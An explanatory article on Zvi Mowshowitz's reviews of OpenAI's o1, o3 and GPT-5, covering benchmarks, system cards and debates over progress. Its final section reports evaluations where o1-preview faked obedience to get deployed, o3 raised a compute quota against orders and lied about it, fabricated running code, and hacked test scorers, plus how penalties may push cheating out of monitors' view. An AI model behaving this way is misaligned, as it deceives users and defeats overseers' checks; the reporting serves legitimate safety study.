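# Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of OpenAI's reasoning models, from o1 to GPT-5

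## The posts, the models and how Mowshowitz reviews them

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. His newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, covers artificial intelligence in a weekly roundup and in long separate posts on major releases. He expects advanced AI to go badly by default, and wrote in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025) that if AI models came to rule the world, "we would probably all die".

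Between September 2024 and August 2025, Mowshowitz reviewed o1, o3 and GPT-5, three releases from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. This written reasoning is called the model's chain of thought.

Each name covers several products, so it is easy to lose track of which one a test or complaint concerns. OpenAI released an early version of o1, called o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The full o1 followed on 5 December, along with a $200-a-month subscription (Romero, 2024, *OpenAI Announces o1 Model And ChatGPT Pro*). Subscribers also got o1 pro, which uses more computation on each question. OpenAI published o3's test scores just before Christmas 2024 but did not release the model to the public until April 2025, together with a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System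 Card* (2025) describes the parts GPT-5 launched with: a fast model that succeeds GPT-4o, a "thinking" model that succeeds o3, a pro setting, and a router that picks between fast and thinking for each query. Only the thinking models reason in the sense used here.

Mowshowitz's posts follow this staggered schedule. He wrote two on the full o1. *o1 Turns Pro* (2024) covers the model's abilities, and *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) covers OpenAI's safety document. He wrote *o3, Oh My* (2024) before the public could try the model, so it relies on OpenAI's presentation and other people's reactions. His full review, *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* (2025), came with the release, and *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (2025) soon followed, focused on a single fault. He wrote a series of posts on GPT-5, ending with *GPT-5s Are Alive: Synthesis* (2025). The following week he added a post on how people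 were misreading the launch. Its title refers to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called r1 and many observers panicked that China had caught up. Mowshowitz thought r1 was good but ordinary, and he thought the gloom over GPT-5 was the opposite mistake.

| Model | Release | Post | Date of post | Verdict in brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | *GPT-o1* | Mid-September 2024 | Big gain in logic and maths; underlying model no smarter |
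| o1, o1 pro | 5 December 2024 | *o1 Turns Pro* | Second week of December 2024 | "Good models, sir" |
| o1, o1 pro | 5 December 2024 | *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* | About 13 December 2024 | Safety document largely describes another version; not acceptable |
| o3 | Announced 20 December 2024 | *o3, Oh My* | Late December 2024 | Startling scores at a high price |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* | April 2025 | Modestly smarter, much more useful, alarmingly deceptive |
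| o3 | 16 April 2025 | *o3 Is a Lying Liar* | Late April 2025 | Loves it, but it makes things up |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | *GPT-5s Are Alive* (several posts) | Week of 11 August 2025 | Clear upgrade over o3, no leap in intelligence |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* | About 18 August 2025 | Botched launch, good models, no stall in progress |

OpenAI has since replaced all of these models. Its current flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked second among all companies' models in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026).

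### How a reasoning model works

An ordinary language model learns to predict text, and further training teaches it to answer in ways people approve of. For o1, OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. The company has not published the full method, but in outline, the model attempts a problem and writes out its working, and training strengthens whatever tended to earn a reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learns over many rounds to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when the current one is failing.

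The method needs a source of reward, which limits what it can teach directly. In an exchange quoted in *o1 Turns Pro*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained that developers could train models to reason only by using tasks with an objectively correct answer, such as calculations and puzzles. For other tasks, they could train a model to imitate people or win their approval. The hope was that habits learned on checkable problems would carry over to the rest. Mowshowitz's impression in December 2024 was that they did to some extent.

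A longer chain of thought helps a language model because the model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word or word-fragment it produces, so writing more lets it do more computation. Writing out the steps also lets it store intermediate results. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* illustrates this with the sum 2+5+4+5−12+7−5. That exact string probably isn't in the training data, and a model that has to give the total immediately may well get it wrong. But "2+5=7" and "7+4=11" probably are in the data, so a model that writes out the running total can reach 6 by steps it has seen before.

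A developer can also use more computation by generating many answers to the same question and choosing among them. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI reported an average of 12% for GPT-4o and 74% for o1 with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1 to 83%, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. OpenAI's chart shows accuracy rising steadily against computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation. Customers can buy this extra computation in the "pro" versions. GPT-5's pro setting, for instance, runs the thinking model with more computation in parallel.

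OpenAI shows users a summary of the chain of thought and keeps the raw text private. It gave competitive advantage and safety as reasons. If the chain reflects what the model is doing, staff can monitor it for signs of problems such as manipulating the user. That works only while the model is not rewarded for cleaning up its reasoning, so OpenAI said it could not train the chain to comply with its policies or please readers. The company also did not want to show users what an unpolished chain might contain.

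### Safety documents and outside testers

A system card reports the safety tests a developer ran on a model and is published with that model. OpenAI's cards cover, among other things, whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether users can trick it into complying, how often it states falsehoods and how often it deceives. A card lets outsiders check the developer's reasoning about a release, as long as the tests apply to the model the public gets. These tests matter more for reasoning models. OpenAI wrote in the *o1 System Card* (2024) that a model able to think about its safety rules may follow them better, and that greater intelligence brings greater risks.

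The last part of a card usually applies the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a release needs. In 2024 the possible ratings were low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI's web edition of the o1 card (2024) states that the company could deploy a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and could keep developing one only if it rated high or below. OpenAI rated o1 medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously.

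OpenAI rewrote the framework days before it released o3. The new version tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI judged o3 to be below "High" in all three. By August 2025 it was treating GPT-5's thinking model as "High" in biology and chemistry, and it released the model with extra safeguards. A model met that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do so and had chosen the rating as a precaution.

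Some of the testing comes from outside the company. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, measures how much work a model can do on its own. It gives the model software for using tools over many steps, sets it tasks, and compares the results with those of people. With software tailored to o1, METR found that the model did about as well as people given two hours per attempt. METR later turned such comparisons into a single figure, the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

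Apollo Research, based in London, tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of those in charge. Its testers typically give the model a goal, often in emphatic terms, and then stage a situation in which deceiving its overseers would serve that goal. A model that deceives them has shown that it can scheme. The test doesn't show how readily the model would scheme in ordinary use, which is what much of the later argument over Mowshowitz's o1 posts is about.

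### How he builds a review

When a system card exists, Mowshowitz reads it in order and argues with it as he goes. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* keeps the card's section numbers. He quotes a passage, puts it in blunter words and says what he would have wanted to know. OpenAI listed four tests of how o1 handles harmful requests and harmless but odd ones. He paraphrased one of them, which used toxic conversations from a public archive, as "the easiest real-world examples we could possibly find". He is wary of high percentages, because the gap between 95% and 99% can matter a great deal when a model has a huge number of users. He noticed that o1 often scored below o1-preview, which made little sense for a better model. He learned only after finishing a first draft that OpenAI had run many of the tests on an earlier saved version of o1.

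He reports benchmarks but puts limited weight on them. "Evals are negative selection", he wrote in *o1 Turns Pro*, by which he seems to mean that a bad score can rule a model out, but you still have to try a model that scores well. For o3, he complained that OpenAI's charts compared it only with other OpenAI models, and he looked for tests run by others. Some of those results were unfavorable to o3. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the smaller o4-mini scored almost twice as high as o3.

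Much of each post consists of quoted user reports, mostly from social media. The users range from professional programmers to OpenAI employees promoting their own product. Mowshowitz weighs the reports partly by the user's reputation. He introduces the developer McKay Wrigley, whose enthusiastic reports appear regularly in these posts, as "always the most impressed person", and he singles out a less enthusiastic report from Riley Goodside, who found that o1 pro mostly made things that had worked half the time work 90% of the time. Mowshowitz also polls his readers. In December 2024, 17% of respondents had already tried o1 pro, and a majority thought it mostly not worth the money.

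Mowshowitz also draws on his own use of the models, though the amount varies a lot. While reviewing o1, he admitted that he had spent a whole day reading and writing with almost no queries to any model. He used o3 more in writing its review than he had used any earlier model, especially to answer questions about its system card. By the time of GPT-5, he was sorting models by how long he was willing to wait for an answer.

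Throughout, he judges a model's everyday usefulness separately from what it implies about danger. He calls the former "mundane utility", a term that supplies standing headings in his weekly roundup, including *AI #83* (2024). An invented fact in a draft email, for example, makes o3 less useful today, and in *AI #114* (2025) he called this "super annoying". He added that the same behaviour indicated much bigger problems to come. The two assessments can also conflict. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar* he was glad that the lies were so implausible, since a crude lie warns people about future models in a way that a subtle one would not. He can therefore recommend a model warmly and be alarmed by it in the same post, and reporting only one of these judgements would misrepresent him.

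The user reports are the weakest part of the method. Mowshowitz described those in his o3 review as "representative", but the users chose to post, usually within days of a launch, and he chose which posts to quote. The reports sometimes conflict with measurements. The economist Tyler Cowen found that the full o1 hallucinated much less, while Mowshowitz noted that it did no better than o1-preview on OpenAI's hallucination tests. Those tests probably used the earlier version, so neither piece of evidence settled the matter. His own experience is no more reliable as a sample. He wrote that o3 did not seem to lie to him, then had to add that it had brazenly done so right after he hit send.

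Reviewing quickly also leads Mowshowitz to miss things. Bored Reading, a site that aggregates blogs, lists his o3 review as his fourth post in about four days. He acknowledged that he had not yet read the new Preparedness Framework that o3's card depended on, and this gap weakens his complaint that the results should have triggered more concern. His quick follow-up on o3's lying was partly a correction, since he conceded that his first review had missed the scale of the problem.

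Some of the strongest claims people made about these models concerned programming. Mowshowitz had not been coding when he reviewed o3 and said he had no informed opinion, so he relied on other people's reports when he recommended o3 for planning and finding bugs and another model for writing the code. Four months later, when he wrote *GPT-5s Are Alive: Synthesis*, he had still been too busy to code, and he said only that GPT-5 and its rival Claude Opus 4.1 were "both plausible choices".

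## How capable he judged o1, o3 and GPT-5 to be

Mowshowitz's verdicts on these models can look inconsistent because he judges three things: how intelligent the underlying model is, how much more it can do with extra time and tools, and how reliably it does what it is able to do. He thought o1 gained mostly from thinking time, o3 from tools, and GPT-5 from making fewer mistakes. He didn't think the underlying model in any of them was much smarter than its predecessor.

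### o1 and "raw G"

In his September 2024 review of o1-preview, Mowshowitz wrote that every mind, human or artificial, has some amount of "raw G", or general intelligence, which combines with knowledge, experience, tools and time to produce what the mind can actually do. As far as he could tell, o1-preview had about as much raw G as GPT-4o, and did better because it had more time and used it better. He thought a smarter model would not come until "GPT-5 or similar".

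His main evidence was that the gains were uneven. In OpenAI's comparisons with GPT-4o, scores rose sharply in physics, maths and formal logic, and on the LSAT, the logic-heavy entrance exam for American law schools. They barely changed in English or public relations. Human judges clearly preferred the new model's answers on coding and maths but saw no difference in writing. You would expect a smarter model to improve at nearly everything, and a model that merely reasons for longer to improve where working through steps helps. He was puzzled that the score on AP Calculus, a high-school exam, rose only from 71 to 83, because he couldn't see what on that test the model should find hard. He also didn't believe a widely shared result that put the model's IQ at about 120, some 30 points above earlier models. He suspected the model had practised on similar puzzles, and pointed out that a person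 given far more time would score higher too.

Mowshowitz put more weight on an informal test by Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics. When Tao asked the model to find known mathematics from a description, it answered perfectly, though he allowed that the training data might have included an online discussion of the question. Overall, Tao found the model mediocre but not completely incompetent at graduate-level work, where earlier models had been incompetent, and called this slightly disappointing. Mowshowitz said he would believe Tao over any fixed benchmark, because Tao could follow his curiosity and adjust the difficulty as he went, though he admitted that nobody could run such a test at scale. He thought that going from incompetent to mediocre was much of the way to expert.

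That seems hard to reconcile with unchanged raw G. His explanation was that the model could now try every standard technique it knew, in every combination, and keep whatever worked. This works on much of graduate maths but fails when a problem needs a new idea.

Mowshowitz didn't propose a way to measure raw G apart from performance, and the uneven gains can't show whether raw G changed. OpenAI trained o1 on problems with checkable answers, so the gains would probably have clustered in maths and logic even if training had made the model smarter in some deeper sense. Giving two models the same time and no tools would be a fairer comparison, but it would still measure performance, and it would put o1 at a disadvantage because OpenAI trained it to reason at length. "Unchanged raw G" is probably best read as a rough prediction that o1 would disappoint wherever extra steps don't help.

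The release of the full o1 tested that prediction within three months. Mowshowitz had concluded that o1-preview wasn't worth using in most cases, but in *o1 Turns Pro* he called the full o1 and o1 pro large improvements, especially on difficult code, maths and science. OpenAI reported that the full o1 made 34% fewer major errors than o1-preview on hard real-world questions. On GPQA, a set of science questions written so that a web search won't answer them, o1 pro scored 79%. One programmer reported that o1 pro had rewritten a file no other model had come close to fixing.

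Some of this fitted his account, since o1-style models still mostly didn't "do their core thing" in areas without definitive answers. But users' praise for o1 pro's recall of facts didn't fit, because recall struck him as close to the opposite of thinking for a long time. "Seems like a clue?" he wrote, without elaborating. He still expected to use Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet for any question it was smart enough to answer. He most wanted o1 pro to have a web browser and a connection to code editors. It had neither, and he thought either would make a huge practical difference.

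### o3: benchmark scores, then tools

OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of o3 focused on benchmark scores. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o3's rating of 2,727 would have ranked it about 175th among human competitors. It scored 87.7% on GPQA, against 78% for o1, and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that the research group Epoch AI had launched the month before, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 25%. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped run that benchmark, had not expected such a score for about another year.

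o3's most disputed result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares and has to work out the rule that turns one into another. François Chollet designed it to resist memorisation. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation, at a cost that may have reached thousands of dollars per puzzle. Critics including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. In *o3, Oh My* Mowshowitz dismissed this objection because the training set was about 300 examples and people practise for tests too. He took another doubt more seriously. The researcher Mike Bober-Irizar had found that language models do much worse on larger grids, even when the rule is no harder, while people don't. o3 may simply have been the first model that could keep a whole grid in view, which Mowshowitz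 wrote "wouldn't be as big a general leap".

He also expected the next jump of this size to take much longer, unless o3 itself sped up the research. Part of the gain came from spending over $1,000 on some tasks, and OpenAI couldn't multiply its spending like that many more times.

Some people, including a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, said that o3 was AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which loosely means an AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Mowshowitz disagreed, but he came closer to agreeing than he would four months later. He wrote that o3 would count as AGI if it handled most tasks as well as it handled code and maths, but it did not. He thought it might already be at AGI level in coding, which he considered the most important area.

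A reader objected that even an o3 that was equally good in every field would fall far short of AGI, because it had no long-term memory, couldn't keep learning, and wasn't built for messy work such as finding the right information online and ignoring the rest. Nobody yet knew how long it could stay on track, or how reliable it was even at maths, where its 25% on FrontierMath might have been a fluke. The objection seems right, because most jobs, unlike contest problems, don't come with everything needed to solve them.

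In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, from April 2025, Mowshowitz called o3 a "modestly more intelligent model" whose real advance was in using tools. While reasoning, o3 could search the web, run Python code, read uploaded files, and examine and generate images. OpenAI had trained it to decide when to use each tool, and it usually finished in under a minute. One user, Mena Fleischman, said o3 felt like o1 would if you had pulled in several relevant search results before every question. Mowshowitz agreed that you could have done that by hand, but said you mostly wouldn't have bothered. He asked o3 more questions because he no longer stopped to wonder whether each one would be a waste of time.

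He argued that o3 "isn't as much smarter under that hood as you might think", and described the gain as "unhobbling", a word from the essay *Situational Awareness* for removing whatever stops a model from using abilities it already has. The mathematician Daniel Litt came close to running the comparison needed to judge raw G. He gave o3 high-level problems and found it excellent when the right tool was available. When it had to reason without tools, it disappointed him and made a lot up, and he thought a user would probably do better with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

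The smaller o4-mini nearly doubled o3's score on FrontierMath and also beat it on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.5 did slightly better than either on average, but o4-mini led on the two hardest tasks. On the hardest, where other models struggled to pass 20%, it reached 87% by writing a 60-line program that used no machine learning. On FrontierMath, o3 even scored slightly below o3-mini, a small model from the previous generation. Mowshowitz called the pattern "a big hint" but did not say of what. The results undercut the December announcement, which had used FrontierMath to showcase o3's intelligence.

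Having tools didn't guarantee that o3 would use good judgment either. When the data scientist Colin Fraser asked it to add numbers of 40 to 100 digits, it got 87% right, although a line of Python would have added them all correctly. Tyler Cowen declared that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans". Mowshowitz found o3's answers to Cowen's examples, such as why a painter's early works cost more than his late ones, rich in detail but basically obvious. A reader checked the painter example and found that the source didn't support one detail. This time Mowshowitz wrote that o3 was definitely not AGI, but he still expected to use it for most of his queries.

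### GPT-5: "good, but not great"

GPT-5 was supposed to be the model that raised raw G. When it arrived in August 2025, Mowshowitz called it "a good, but not great, model", then corrected himself because OpenAI had released several models under one name. His verdicts on them in *GPT-5s Are Alive: Synthesis* vary widely. He found GPT-5-Fast not much better than GPT-4o, except that it flattered users less. Auto, which uses the router, seemed to him a poor product for paying users. He considered Thinking a substantial upgrade over o3, and Pro a substantial upgrade over o3-pro, although later in the post he summed up other users' view as "better, but not a ton better". In OpenAI's own comparison, outside experts preferred Pro's answers to Thinking's 67.8% of the time.

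GPT-5's benchmark results were respectable. It took first place on LMArena, where people vote between anonymous answers, though not by a stunning margin. It got much better at finding information in very long documents. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI measured 59% for GPT-5 at medium effort and 63% for Claude Opus 4.1. Scores hardly rose on tests that resemble AI research. On PaperBench, which measures how well a model can reproduce published papers, the score went from 22% to 24%.

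Mowshowitz concluded that GPT-5 was "not a large increase in base capabilities and intelligence". He guessed that most of the effective improvement came from its lower hallucination rate, and that this might even explain all of its modest gains on benchmarks, including METR's time horizon.

METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with an error range of roughly one to four and a half hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that such a figure doesn't mean GPT-5 can work alone for two hours, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people.

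METR also estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. If GPT-5's main gain was reliability, as Mowshowitz guessed, this stricter measure should have risen more than the ordinary time horizon. It rose by a quarter, from 20 minutes for o3 to 25 for GPT-5, while the ordinary time horizon rose by half. Mowshowitz noticed that the 80% result was no better than the recent trend and called it curious. Making fewer false statements in conversation may be a different skill from finishing long tasks without a mistake.

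### Had progress stalled?

In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, published the week after his reviews, Mowshowitz focused less on GPT-5 than on what people were concluding from it. He began with the botched launch, which gave many people a bad first experience and led some to judge the whole release by the Fast version. The name also led people to compare the release with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had already released much of the progress since GPT-4 in GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so the last step looked small. OpenAI also hadn't tried to build the biggest model it could. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company could have made "another giant model" but didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who would want it, so it tried to keep running costs down. Mowshowitz argued that people who overlooked all this mistook a cheap, incremental product for the limit of what AI companies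 could do, and inferred that progress had stalled.

His larger worry was that officials in Washington would believe GPT-5 had failed. Dave Kasten, whom people there consult about AI policy, reported that acquaintances who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that it had. Mowshowitz feared that officials would stop preparing for AGI and loosen the limits on selling advanced chips to China. This is the weakest part of his argument, and he partly concedes this. The administration had prioritized market share months before GPT-5 came out, and he described the launch as its latest talking point, adding that "it changes nothing".

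In a *Financial Times* article on whether AI was "hitting a wall", Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said that people had expected GPT-5 to show them something totally new and hadn't got it. Marcus went further, saying that GPT-5 had been the central icon of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling up models, and that it hadn't worked. Mowshowitz accepted Wolf's observation but rejected Marcus's conclusion. He did think GPT-5 was strong evidence against the very fastest scenarios for AI progress, and weak evidence that progress would be slower in general.

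Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, explained why GPT-5 should only slightly change estimates of when AGI will arrive. If GPT-5 wasn't built on a larger base model, as Epoch AI argued, the reason might be that larger base models have stopped bringing worthwhile gains, that the next one is taking longer, or that customers don't need one yet. Only the first would delay AGI by much, and then only if AGI requires larger base models.

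METR's figures offer a way to check.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min (newer task set) | 1 h 3 min (newer task set) |

In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, the best time horizon doubled about every seven months. At that pace, starting from o3, it would have reached about 2 hours 13 minutes by GPT-5's release, almost exactly what METR found. But Mowshowitz had written in April that reasoning models seemed to be speeding up the trend. If time horizons had been doubling every four months, as some people hoped, GPT-5 should have reached nearly three hours. GPT-5's error range includes both predictions and o3's score, so one release couldn't show whether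 progress was slowing.

For a few months the sceptics' case looked better. METR measured Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 113 minutes, below GPT-5. A participant in a LessWrong discussion started by tdko then wrote that the expected "faster exponential" had not held up, but allowed that new results might soon prove this wrong. Someone replied that comparing different companies' models was misleading, since Anthropic's previous best had been 80 minutes. OpenAI's next step was also small. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a range of 75 to 350 minutes and judged it an on-trend improvement.

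Six months after GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about six times its time horizon. Part of that increase may come from METR's change of tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, estimating the rest, and found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. The 80% figure grew more slowly, to two and a half times GPT-5's. Even so, neither number looks like a stall. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to a different benchmark, found that the horizon doubled about every five months, with a single curve fitting the data well from June 2023 to February 2026. Its human completion times are estimates by language models, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the curve doesn't flatten around GPT-5.

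Mowshowitz was right that AI progress didn't stall with GPT-5. But the biggest jump came from an Anthropic model, so it is consistent with the sceptics' narrower complaint that GPT-5 itself was a modest step. Mowshowitz shared that complaint.

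## Hallucination, lying and scheming

Mowshowitz guessed that GPT-5 improved on o3 mainly by making fewer false statements. He had earlier treated o3's false statements as a sign of worse to come. How strong a sign they are depends on what the model was doing when it made them, and the usual terms for this, "hallucination", "lying" and "scheming", overlap in meaning.

A hallucination is any false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI also counts it as deception if the chain of thought includes evidence that the statement was made up. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user discussing brownie recipes asked o1-preview for more references. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it couldn't retrieve web addresses and "should format plausible ones", then gave the user twelve references that didn't exist. Reward hacking is scoring well on a measured objective while defeating its purpose,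 for instance by editing the program that awards the score. A model can do this openly, whereas scheming is covert and requires a goal that the model keeps pursuing even when its overseers want something else.

### The dispute over o1-preview

Apollo Research tested o1-preview for scheming before its September 2024 release. In the central test, as OpenAI described it, Apollo gave the model a goal and pushed it hard to pursue that goal, but didn't tell it to deceive anyone. The model then opened a file and found that its "developers" wanted something different. To check whether the model would fake obedience, following the developers only when its deployment depended on it, Apollo varied what else the model found. In some runs it found evidence that it would be deployed only if it went along with the developers, while in others it found that it was already deployed with little oversight.

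o1-preview sometimes did exactly that. In one run, where its goal was to maximise economic growth, it wrote that it would pick the developers' preferred strategy during testing so that it could get deployed and pursue its own goal afterwards. It also sometimes manipulated data to make its choices look closer to what the developers wanted. Apollo concluded that o1-preview had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, of a kind that people could usually read in the model's output. It didn't believe the model could cause a catastrophe this way, though it said its tests couldn't rule that out.

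In his September 2024 review, Mowshowitz wrote that the alignment problems Eliezer Yudkowsky had long predicted were "here, and inevitable", and that they arise "the moment a model has something resembling a goal and ability to reason".

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that o1-preview had deceived only fictional characters whom Apollo had labelled developers, and had done so in pursuit of the goal that Apollo, the actual user, had given it. Unlike real developers, these characters couldn't rewrite the prompt, and they apparently couldn't read the chain of thought in which the model spelled out its plan. Mowshowitz had anticipated part of this objection in his post, arguing that people will give AI systems goals, sometimes in language like Apollo's. Nostalgebraist thought this changed the subject, because one could complain that a model lies about following your instructions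 or that it follows them too faithfully, but not both.

Mowshowitz answered that the two complaints don't conflict. On his view, a model schemes whenever scheming would serve the goal it is pursuing. It schemes for the user if the goal came from the user, and may scheme against the user if the goal came from somewhere else. Another commenter asked where "inevitable" came from. Apollo had more or less told the model not to accept correction, so the prompt was itself something that had gone wrong. And a single report couldn't show inevitability even if it included every problem on Mowshowitz's list. For that you would at least have to remove the prompt's pressure and see whether the model still schemed.

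Much of this disagreement is about which probability matters. Many technical researchers want to know how likely a model is to scheme when its developers have given it a good objective, while Mowshowitz wants to know how likely it is to scheme for any reason, including that somebody gave it a bad one. Apollo's test is relevant to his question because it showed that o1-preview, given an emphatic goal and overseers who stood in the way, could work out for itself that deception would help. But the test can't show how often training leaves a model with a conflicting goal of its own, and "inevitable" is a guess without some idea of how often that happens.

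Apollo's later tests of o3 gave him somewhat better evidence. In one, Apollo allotted an agent 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and told it not to change the quota. The agent raised a quota to 500 credits and, when an administrator asked about it, said it had stayed within the limit. Apollo had again pressed the model towards its goal, but the agent wasn't simply following instructions, since it broke an explicit one and then lied about it. Still, o3 scored lower than o1 on Apollo's scheming tests overall, which doesn't suggest that scheming was rising steadily with capability.

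### o3's false statements

The complaint that o3 lied came mostly from ordinary use. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, caught it inventing facts three times in about ten hours. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, Mowshowitz quoted a user who had asked o3 where to get oatmeal. After working for eight seconds, o3 told the user that it had made several phone calls to check.

OpenAI's own tests had similar results. PersonQA is a set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 got 59% of the questions right and 33% wrong, while o1 got 47% right and 16% wrong. The models presumably declined to answer the rest. Out of 100 questions, then, o1 answered 63 and o3 answered 92, a net increase of 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones.

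OpenAI explained that o3 makes both more true claims and more false ones because it "tends to make more claims overall". Mowshowitz objected that o3 "shouldn't be making more claims" if this is the result. The arithmetic mostly supports him, since answering those extra questions helps the user only if a wrong answer does less than about 70% as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer may easily do more harm than that when the user can't tell it from a right one. OpenAI called the effect minor on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, but o3 gave only 2 more right answers per hundred than o1 on that test, and 7 more wrong ones.

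When o1 launched in December 2024, OpenAI reported that it got 55% of PersonQA questions right and 20% wrong. For the o3 comparison, OpenAI used the latest version of o1, which apparently answered fewer questions. Compared with the launch version, o3 gave 17 more answers per 100 questions, of which 4 were right and 13 wrong. This makes o3 look worse than OpenAI's comparison did, so the result depends a lot on which version of o1 is used. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA, and he wasn't sure that one such score deserved dozens of headlines.

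PersonQA doesn't measure whether o3 knew that it was wrong. Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, came closer to testing this. Its human testers and AI agents held over a thousand conversations with a pre-release version of o3 that had no tools for running code. In 71 of them, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, "outside of ChatGPT". Transluce also counted 352 cases in which o3 made up detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run.

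One user asked for a random prime number and then challenged the answer. o3 claimed to have checked it with SymPy, a mathematics program, and showed the supposed output. The number was divisible by 3. o3 then blamed a typing mistake and said it had lost the real prime to a clipboard glitch. A researcher later found a case in which o3's summarised reasoning included a plan to tell the truth, but o3 made something up in its answer.

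These counts aren't rates for ordinary users, because Transluce was looking for strange behaviour and the released model usually had real tools. But a false claim to have run code is harder to excuse than a wrong birthday, because a model with no code tool has no real run to misremember. Transluce suspected that training was responsible. If a model is rewarded for a correct final answer, a blind guess isn't penalised and is sometimes rewarded. Pretending to run code may also help it reach the right answer on some problems, and the pretence may then carry over into conversation.

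GPT-5 seems to have reversed much of this. OpenAI found that, on prompts resembling real ChatGPT use, the thinking model's rate of false claims was 65% lower than o3's, and 78% fewer of its responses contained a major factual error. The grader was a language model whose judgments matched those of human checkers on 75% of claims. Mowshowitz noticed that the gain nearly disappeared on SimpleQA, where wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40%, and wondered whether SimpleQA was a useful test. A likely reason for the gap is that the model can leave uncertain claims out of a long answer, while on a short question it can only guess or decline. Web access doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-5 also made far fewer errors than o3 on long, open-ended answers with browsing turned off.

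### Cheating, and whether punishment hides it

METR found that o3 cheated on some of its tests without being prompted to. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled the function that would have measured its running time properly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's general software tasks and around 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

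METR partly explained the difference by noting that o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to get around and may have given o3 the idea of doing so. When o3 was released, METR reported 7 attempts to cheat in 164 runs of research tasks, or about 4%. It later read every run in the affected groups of tasks and found many failed attempts that a search for suspiciously high scores had missed.

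o3 wasn't confused about what people wanted. After it planned the graphics-chip cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented one task as helping scientists with real research, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR thought the model could probably tell that the framing was contrived.

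In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, Mowshowitz stressed that nobody had done anything to cause o3's cheating beyond "assigning it a task". The cheating is much better evidence than Apollo's o1-preview test for his claim that misalignment appears by default, because METR supplied no conflicting goal and the model cheated even when told not to. It's poor evidence of scheming, though, because o3 generally described what it was doing and, in one program, labelled its own method a "cheating route".

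Mowshowitz found this openness reassuring and expected developers to destroy it by accident. If a developer penalizes a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating in ways the monitor misses, and undetected cheating still earns the reward. The penalty therefore removes clumsy cheats but leaves subtle ones, while the developer sees the measured rate fall and thinks the problem is solved. Mowshowitz added that a penalty in training may teach a model only that it shouldn't cheat in training.

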